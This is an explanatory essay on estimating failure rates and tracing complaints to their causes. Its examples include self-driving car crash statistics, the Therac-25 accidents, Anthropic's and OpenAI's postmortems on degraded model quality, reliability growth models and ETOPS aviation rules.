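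These are a company's figures about its own product, though it takes the crashes from reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator. IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, using older data and less of it. Its researchers first had to make the reports comparable with those on human drivers. Until 2025 a self-driving car company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of that 22% over about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where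 there was little data. *Rise of the machines*, the full study, also reports that the self-driving cars were seldom the main contributor to their crashes.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. It also has no separate figure for deaths. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

### When the exposure is unknown

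A drug regulator often doesn't know how many people have taken a medicine, and an outside body that collects complaints about AI usually doesn't know how many conversations people have had with each model. Both can still check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The proportional reporting ratio divides that share by the same problem's share of reports about all other products.

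For example, a complaints website might receive 400 reports about the new version of an AI model, 12 of which are about invented court cases. Of its 6,000 reports about other versions, 30 are about invented court cases. The ratio is

(12 ÷ 400) ÷ (30 ÷ 6,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

Because 12 is a small number, the 95% range for the ratio is wide, about 3 to 12. But even a ratio of 3 would be a good reason to investigate.

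The ratio of 6 doesn't show that the new version invents court cases six times as often as the others. Perhaps people had 400,000 conversations with the new version and a million with the others. Complaints about invented cases would then have arrived at the same rate for both, 30 per million conversations. The ratio would be 6 only because users of the new version complained much less about everything else, with one complaint of any kind per thousand conversations instead of six. The ratio can also miss a deterioration. If a new version made every kind of failure three times as common, each kind of complaint would still make up the same share of the total, and all the ratios would be 1.

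Publicity also distorts the ratio, since an article about invented cases in the new version would lead more people to report them. Even a real excess might come from the users rather than the model, for instance if lawyers switched to the new version first. The ratio therefore helps a developer decide which complaints to investigate first, but the developer still needs the exposure to work out how often the failure happens.

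### What a clean record shows

Sometimes there are no failures to count. A product that has never failed may still have a substantial probability of failing, and the length of the record limits how large that probability can be. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

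(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 test conversations may therefore still give them in up to 0.3% of conversations. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would be up to 30,000 a day.

Tesla's head of AI said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). With no incidents in 380,000 miles, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so Tesla's record was too short to rule out a crash rate nearly twice as high. The claim also depends on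 which incidents Tesla considered notable.

The limit of 3/*n* assumes that somebody notices and records every failure. If customers report only 5% of failures, then *n* uses without a complaint show only that *p* is below about 60/*n*, a limit twenty times higher than if somebody had checked every result.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting a limit on it, would take 96 deaths. At the human rate, that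 means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and a safer car would take even longer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one could show that a car injured people no more often than human drivers do.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that self-driving cars were safe enough. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, mostly by running a public service, and still has no statistically significant result on deaths.

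Some software has to be far more reliable than a car. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, so testing alone would take far too long, as Butler and Finelli found for a similar requirement.

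Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose programmers repaired faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even testing, good engineering practice and mathematical models of a system's parts together could not show that complex software met such a requirement.

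### Why a new version weakens old evidence

All these calculations assume that the probability of failure stays the same from trial to trial, but an update can change it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the repair caused. A strict developer would therefore restart the count after every update. Ten million conversations without a failure on the old version and 10,000 on the new one would put the upper limit on the probability of failure at 3 in 10 million for the old version and 3 in 10,000 for the new one.

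Starting from zero is too strict if engineers have good reasons to think the update is harmless. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, makes a similar objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Nobody would put a self-driving car on the road without other grounds for confidence, so the author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

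The conclusion engineers draw from a record without failures depends on their starting estimate. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an update introduced a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, and a 90% chance that it introduced none. After 30,000 conversations without the failure, the 10% falls to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall only to about 5%. The lower starting estimate might suit a small change to the wording of a menu, while retraining the model calls for a higher one because it can alter answers to unrelated questions. The weakness of this method is that engineers may start out too confident, and a short record without failures will do little to correct them.

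Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few miles for each release. Recent releases count for more because the fleet has grown. The combined rate is a good measure of how the service has affected road safety so far, but it cannot show that the newest release is as safe as the average. Waymo relies on a separate evaluation before each release to show that.

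A popular chatbot builds up use much faster than a fleet of cars, so its developer can learn within days how often a new version makes common mistakes, if somebody checks a sample of the conversations. Rare failures take longer to measure, and the next version may be released before there is enough data. A failure rate also depends on who uses the product. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a failure rate that a law firm measured, even if both use the same version of the same model.

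### Why AI incident databases don't give rates

Public databases of AI incidents lack most of the data these calculations need. Even their definitions of an incident differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts cases where harm nearly happened, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. This is a sensible way to find more cases, but the total can rise just because a few contributors have become more active.

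The databases also have no agreed way to count a failure that recurs. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer about refunds to 500 passengers, one database might record a single incident and another might record several. Most importantly, the databases don't record how much people used each system. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident descriptions only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

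One well-documented account of how a failure happened, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, is enough to show other developers that it can happen and what to test for, even if the case is unusual. Ranking causes by how often they appear in such accounts is much riskier, because dull failures seldom make the news.

Pan and colleagues propose a shared collection of field records that would link each failure to the amount of use, the software version, and the tools and permissions the system had at the time. AI developers could supply much of this, since they can count conversations and tool calls automatically. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage and a list of its crashes in downloadable form. It was the only company in the crash data IIHS examined whose crash rate the researchers could calculate.

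## Tracing a complaint to its cause

A failure rate shows how often something goes wrong, but engineers also need to know why before they can fix it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker received several reports of burned patients and spent ten months denying them or blaming the wrong part. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government records.

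### Why the maker disbelieved the hospitals

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist said he then asked the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it to a safe strength. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

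About seven weeks after that, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, and pressed it again after each of the next three stops. Operators were used to this, and at another clinic the machine reported about 40 faults on some days. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but suspected a switch that sensed the position of a turntable inside the machine. They redesigned the switch system, and AECL claimed this had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. It admitted to the regulator that it could not be sure of the cause.

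AECL's claim of improvement made the next report easier to dismiss. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the promised improvement had kept the staff from suspecting an overdose. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that apparently no similar injuries had occurred. By then it knew about Hamilton and had received notice of a lawsuit from the patient in Marietta. Each hospital had seen one puzzling injury, and only AECL could connect all three, but it had no procedure for following up reports.

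### How a hospital reproduced the fault

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was far too low, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had received a huge overdose, and he died five months later. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without seeing Malfunction 54, and suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

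This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and went through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After many attempts they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast they typed. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to type faster, and the error appeared.

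The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator corrected the treatment type and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, one part of the software kept the settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable into position for electrons. X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does, because a filter absorbs most of it. With the turntable set for electrons, the filter was not in the beam's path. The beam also overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed too small a dose. Only a practised typist was likely to be fast enough to trigger the fault, so careful engineers could test for a long time without finding it.

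An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but its hardware stopped the beam and blew a fuse. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students arrived, then none blew for months. The centre's physicist made the connection only after he heard about the accidents in Tyler. The blown fuses were near misses, but the people replacing them had considered them only a nuisance.

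### From complaint to cause

An investigation usually has five steps, though engineers often have to go back and repeat one:

1. Check whether complaints have risen above their usual level.
2. Group the reports by symptom and by what the affected customers have in common.
3. Reproduce the failure under the customers' conditions, including details that seem irrelevant, such as typing speed.
4. Look for a change to the product that happened at the right time and reached the right customers.
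5. Confirm the cause by undoing the change and seeing whether the failure stops. If it is safe to do so, restore the change and see whether the failure returns.

At Hamilton, AECL went straight from a suspicion to a repair, without having made the failure happen even once.

Grouping complaints can reveal a problem that is too small to notice in the total. Suppose an AI developer normally receives about 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100. A new bug affects one group of servers, which handles 0.8% of requests, and makes users three times as likely to complain about those requests. Complaints about them rise from eight a day to 24, which brings the total to 1,016, well within the normal range. But if the developer sorts complaints by the server that handled each request, it can see that one group's complaints have tripled. With an average of eight a day, chance alone would produce 24 or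 more on fewer than one day in 100,000. A developer that tries hundreds of groupings will find some unusual counts by chance, so it should check any suspicious group against the next few days' complaints.

If the bug spread to 16% of requests, the total would rise to 1,320, which would be hard to miss even without grouping.

### Three bugs at once in 2025

The percentages in that example come from a real case. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's public report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

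From 5 August, the software mistakenly sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work among servers happened to send many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A follow-up message usually went to the same server as the previous message, so some users got one bad answer after another while others had no trouble.

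The second bug came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, and a few people who asked questions in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third bug was the hardest to find. Claude picks each word at random from a list of the likelier ones. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, sometimes dropped the most likely word from that list. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when engineers removed the fix because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The failure depended on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

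Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The engineers knew that complaints were increasing, but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not suspect the routine change they had made that day. The company's privacy rules also kept them from seeing many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

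Users' reports helped even after the engineers had found a bug. On 4 September, Anthropic undid the change behind the compiler problem for the model Haiku 3.5. It then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same fault, and undid the change there too. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a sensible precaution, but it never reproduced the fault on that model, so the cause remained unconfirmed there.

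### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints rose again in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model, and the model itself had not changed.

| In effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found it less intelligent |
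| 26 March to 10 April | Claude Code deleted old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| 16 April to 20 April | A new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools | It wrote worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company thought users would prefer it. It announced the change in an in-product message and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. The tests had measured the loss of quality, but Anthropic learned how much customers minded it only from their complaints.

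The second change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and many staff used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tried the public build. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Other users had been complaining that they reached their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused.

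The third change, an instruction added to Claude Code's standing instructions, had shown no sign of harm in weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models they tested, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so they withdrew the instruction. A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model normally succeeds at 70% of tasks, a developer would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%, though fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

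### Promising explanations that need testing

Customers can supply evidence as well as complaints. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 of her team's Claude Code session files. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she found Claude had begun to edit code after reading fewer files, and needed more correction. Her analysis was better evidence than a general impression because it compared recorded behaviour over time. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a rival theory, that people had grown used to the tool and were noticing flaws they had once forgiven. This might explain why users were disappointed, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files.

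InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Laurenzo's findings as a close match for the three causes. But she found that the shift began in late February, before any of the three changes, so something else may have contributed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thought she had misread part of the data. He explained on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it.

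Cherny also read five conversations that a user had identified for him. He reported that, according to the product's records, all five had run at high effort, which ruled out the change of 4 March as the cause. Claude had invented details, such as a version number, in turns where it did no reasoning, and had been right in turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still had poor results and sent new examples. Anthropic's postmortem does not list this feature among the causes.

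### What the earlier promises covered

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating users' reports.

The promise of better evaluations was the most relevant to the 25-word limit. The tests before release missed the harm that a broader set later found, so Anthropic had a suitable evaluation but did not run it in time. Continuous checks could have caught the misrouted requests of 2025, but not necessarily the faults of 2026. Claude Code controls what is sent to the model, and a check that sends its questions directly to the servers bypasses it. A check that went through Claude Code would still have had to leave a session idle for an hour. Better tools for investigating reports might have helped with the deletion bug, though Anthropic doesn't discuss this. None of the promises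 would have prevented the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic already knew that the change lowered quality a little.

In both years, users also encountered combinations of conditions that Anthropic's checks had not covered. In 2025 they supplied examples of strange output and patterns across different uses. In 2026 Anthropic credited the discovery of the problems to people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. It promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same build as customers, and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

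### Criticism of the delay

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that some had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, was glad Anthropic was addressing the problem but called a month's wait "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security firm, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. TrustedSec and Veracode measured different things, and Veracode's figures are little evidence of a decline.

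Anthropic denied lacking transparency and pointed out that the postmortem gave specific technical causes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) notes that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. The article quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of a software consultancy, who praised the postmortem's detail but said that during an incident developers most need to hear that someone is investigating.

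This criticism seems fair. Anthropic could not have explained the deletion bug in March, when it did not yet understand the cause. But it had begun to investigate complaints early that month, and could have said so prominently and asked for the examples it needed. Users on Hacker News complained that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's report while, elsewhere on the forum, Cherny was looking into a possible fault. One user defended Cherny, saying that new data had arrived in the five hours between his two replies.

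OpenAI has since handled similar problems with quicker but much shorter statements. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* describes complaints in May 2026 about GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The head of Codex publicly acknowledged the complaints and announced the next day that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance. OpenAI did not say what the issues were or publish a formal postmortem. In October it posted a notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), on its public status page while it was still investigating. Customers who read such a notice can at least stop looking for the fault in their own work, but other developers can learn little from it.

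### When complaints share a cause

Sometimes an investigation finds no single large fault, as when OpenAI looked into complaints that Codex had become worse around September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team's own use and main statistics showed no decline. The company changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used. Engineers sorted through more than 100 reports a day, and a small group spent a week proposing causes and testing each one.

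The engineers found several modest problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation to make room for more, and this was happening in a growing share of sessions. Part of the apparent decline therefore came from a change in how people used the product. The engineers also ruled out some possible causes, including recent changes to Codex's instructions.

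Together, these cases suggest what to compare when complaints seem scattered:

| Evidence | Suggests a shared cause | Suggests several causes, or none |
|---|---|---|
| When the trouble began | Within days of one change | Over many months, or only after a popular post about it |
| Symptom | Strange and specific, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Vague, such as "it seems less clever" |
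| Who is affected | People who share a version, setting or server | People with no more in common than customers in general |
| Older version under the same conditions | Works properly | Fails just as often |
| After undoing the change | The complaints stop | The complaints continue, or only some of them stop |

No single row is decisive. Complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent were vague, but they had real causes. Contradictory reports are also weak evidence against a fault, because a bug may affect only some requests, and several bugs may overlap. Asking each user when the trouble began can help. In April 2026, a user whose problems started on 5 March and another whose problems started on 27 March might have described them in the same words, but the likely causes were different.

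Similar injuries from the Therac-25 also had different causes. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima received a fatal overdose and developed a striped burn like the one the hospital had failed to explain a year earlier. AECL's engineers again found nothing wrong with the hardware. They then examined the software and found a second fault, unrelated to the typing error in Tyler.

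## Repairing the fault and checking that the repair worked

After the typing error was discovered in Tyler in 1986, AECL told hospitals to disable the Therac-25's cursor-up key, by removing its cap and taping the switch underneath, so that operators could not make quick corrections. Leveson and Turner recount that the US regulator objected because AECL's letter did not explain the danger. The measure also did not fix the second fault, which caused the fatal overdose in Yakima nine months later. American and Canadian regulators then advised hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and AECL eventually added hardware that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

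### Choosing a response

Disabling the key was a workaround, stopping routine treatment was a restriction of use, and the new hardware was a corrective action. A company can also roll a product back to an earlier version or recall it.

| Response | Speed | Reach | Risk of new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes to hours, if the product runs on the company's own servers | Everyone who uses the service | Low, but the old version's faults return |
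| Workaround | Hours to days | Only customers who hear about it and follow it | Low to moderate, since people forget or improvise |
| Restriction of use | Hours to days | Everyone it covers, including people the fault would never have harmed | Low, though users may turn to something worse |
| Corrective action | Days to years | Only new products, unless the company also changes those in use | Highest, because the design changes |
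| Recall | Days for a software update, months or years for hardware | Products in use, except those whose owners don't respond | The same as for the correction it delivers |

While people are in danger, speed matters most, so a company will often contain the failure by rolling back to an earlier version or restricting the product, and correct the cause later. A rollback works only if the earlier version is free of the fault. If a bank redesigns its website and an AI agent starts paying the wrong bills, last month's version of the agent will probably fail on the new website too. The old version may also have security holes that attackers have since learned about.

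A company can limit the harm from a new fault in a correction by releasing the correction in stages. Suppose the fault causes one failure in 10,000 sessions, and the service handles 10 million sessions a day. If everyone gets the correction at once, it causes about 1,000 failures on the first day. If 1% of users get it first, it causes about ten, which may be enough for engineers to notice the fault and stop the release.

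### Whether repairs are adding up

Engineers can check one repair by watching for the failure it should have stopped. To judge a whole programme of repairs, they check whether failures of every kind are becoming rarer. The usual tool for this goes back to J. T. Duane of General Electric, who noticed in 1962 that failure rates fell in a regular way as running time built up. His data covered five types of system, including aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter from a defence manual that Britain's Safety and Reliability Society makes available. Larry Crow, of a US Army analysis centre called AMSAA, later turned Duane's observation into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. Failures arrive at random in this model, and the expected number by time *t* is

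*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures occur at a constant rate. If β is below 1, they become rarer, which is reliability growth. If β is above 1, they become more frequent.

For example, suppose a system fails 50 times in its first 1,000 hours and β is 0.6. By 10,000 hours the expected total is 50 × 10^0.6, or about 199. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβ*t*^(β − 1), which equals β*N*(*t*)/*t*. It falls from 0.6 × 50/1,000 = 0.030 per hour to 0.6 × 199/10,000 = 0.012 per hour. Dividing all 199 failures by 10,000 hours would give 0.020, which overstates the current rate because it includes failures whose causes engineers have since removed.

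Each halving of the failure rate also takes longer than the last. With β at 0.6, halving the rate requires about 5.7 times as much total running time, so the rate at 10,000 hours would not halve until about 57,000 hours.

Engineers estimate β from the times of the failures. If *n* failures occurred at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and observation ended at time *T*, the standard estimate is

β = *n* ÷ [ln(*T*/*t*₁) + ln(*T*/*t*₂) + … + ln(*T*/*t*ₙ)]

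Failures that bunch near the start make the logarithms large and β small. Even with 50 failures, the 95% range around a β estimate of 0.6 runs from about 0.43 to 0.77. The forecast for 10,000 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 135 to 290 failures, even if the formula is right.

The formula may also be wrong for the case at hand, because Duane's pattern came from programmes in which engineers modified the product promptly after each failure. If they stop doing so, the failure rate will stop falling, but the formula will still predict improvement. Conversely, engineers often save up repairs and make them together after a test. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence systems, notes that the estimate at the end of the last test generally leaves out improvements made afterwards.

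Sometimes the failure rate falls although nobody has improved the design. SaRS gives the example of burn-in, in which a factory runs each item for a while and discards those that fail early, so the items it delivers are more reliable. Failures also become rarer as users get used to a new product and stop misusing it. People who use a chatbot may similarly learn which questions it answers badly and stop asking them. Complaints would then fall as if the chatbot had improved, and rise again when new customers arrived.

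For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest adding the versions of the AI model, its tools and the documents it consults to the growth model, so that engineers can compare failures before and after each change. This is better than fitting one smooth curve across several versions, but it leaves engineers with fewer failures to learn from for each version. A trend can also look more certain than it is when monthly counts vary a lot, as with the Californian disengagements.

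Duane's curve isn't always the best one. In *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kamins (1968) examined the accidents of all jet fighters that the US Air Force had used substantially by 1963. He compared a learning curve (the family that includes Duane's formula) with a hyperbolic model of reliability growth, and preferred the hyperbolic model because it followed the trends more accurately, was easier to use and gave meaningful confidence limits. Crow's work in the 1970s made confidence limits available for Duane's formula too, but the hyperbolic model's better fit is still a reason to try more than one curve.

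The same study found that safety-related reliability improved with years of service, provided that the Air Force maintained the aircraft thoroughly and kept improving them. It also found that carrying over a lot of technical experience from the same company's previous model might improve safety at least as much as adding a second engine.

### Why the last faults are hard to remove

Reliability growth slows because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Edward Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, used records of customers' problems to estimate how often faults caused failures in nine IBM products. These products were the source of the faults Littlewood and Strigini mention, which appear only about once in 5,000 years. In the first product, fewer than 2% of the faults each caused a failure at least once every five years. These accounted for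 about two thirds of all failures, while the rarest third of faults accounted for less than 1%. A few repairs can therefore prevent most failures, but later repairs achieve very little.

A repair can also be faulty itself. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes made after release to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong. Some did not cure the original fault, and others introduced a new one. Of the wrong fixes, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of several tasks, went wrong most often, at 39%. The Therac-25's typing error was a concurrency bug. Operating systems are unusually intricate, so the rates may be lower for simpler programs.

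Together these results suggest when to stop fixing faults. If a program runs on 10,000 machines and has a fault that makes each machine fail once in 5,000 years on average, the fault causes two failures a year in total. Say a fix has a 15% chance of introducing a worse fault, which would make each machine fail once in 50 years. The new fault would cause 200 failures a year, so the fix would cause an expected 30 failures a year to prevent two. But if customers' reports allow the company to find and remove the new fault within two weeks, the fix would cause only about one expected failure in total, and would be worthwhile. A company that hears about failures quickly can therefore keep fixing faults for longer.

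The calculation changes if the rare failure can kill someone, because two a year may be far too many. It also fails for security flaws, since an attacker who knows of a flaw can trigger it at will. It is usually sensible to record a rare, harmless fault and repair it in the next major version, which will go through full testing anyway.

### Widening permission as the record grows

A company or regulator can also respond to a doubtful record by limiting what a product may do, and relax the limit as evidence accumulates. Aviation regulators do this for airliners with two engines. From 1953, American rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines regulators had in mind, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow approved twins to fly up to 120 minutes away, under rules known as ETOPS.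 It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and has since allowed more.

The FAA sets a threshold for how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over the world fleet for the previous 12 months. The threshold is stricter for longer distances:

| Permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 |

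A ten-hour flight with two engines adds up to 20 engine-hours. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one engine shuts down during the flight is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the other also fails during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 million. At the stricter rate of 0.02, with a three-hour diversion, the chance of both is about 1 in 42 million. The risk of losing both engines is therefore about three quarters lower, even though the aircraft is allowed to fly farther from an airport.

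Engines on the same aircraft do not always fail independently. In 2001 a badly fitted part caused a fuel leak in one engine of an Air Transat Airbus over the Atlantic. The crew did not recognise the leak and fed that side with fuel from the other tank until both engines stopped. They then glided to the Azores. To reduce the risk of both engines failing from the same cause, ETOPS rules limit when one mechanic may do the same work on both during one maintenance visit.

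Under the rules of the 1980s, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval, and an airline needed a year's experience flying up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport before it could fly up to 180 minutes away. When the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, the FAA approved it for 180 minutes based instead on a very large test programme and lessons from earlier models. If engine shutdowns exceed the threshold, the manufacturer has to investigate, and the FAA can require repairs or reduce the permitted distance.

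A company could widen an AI agent's permissions in a similar way. The agent might first draft refunds for staff to approve, then issue refunds of up to £50 on its own, and later issue larger ones. The company would set a maximum rate of wrong refunds for each stage. A new model that replaces the agent should start with narrower permissions unless the company has good evidence that the old agent's record still applies.

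### A recall that did not end the failures

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can change their software remotely, so it can carry out a recall without waiting for owners to respond. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the company's account of the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been harmless until a release dated 20 August changed another part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove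 on.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had increased, and the company released a software fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Every affected car had it by the time Waymo filed the recall. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

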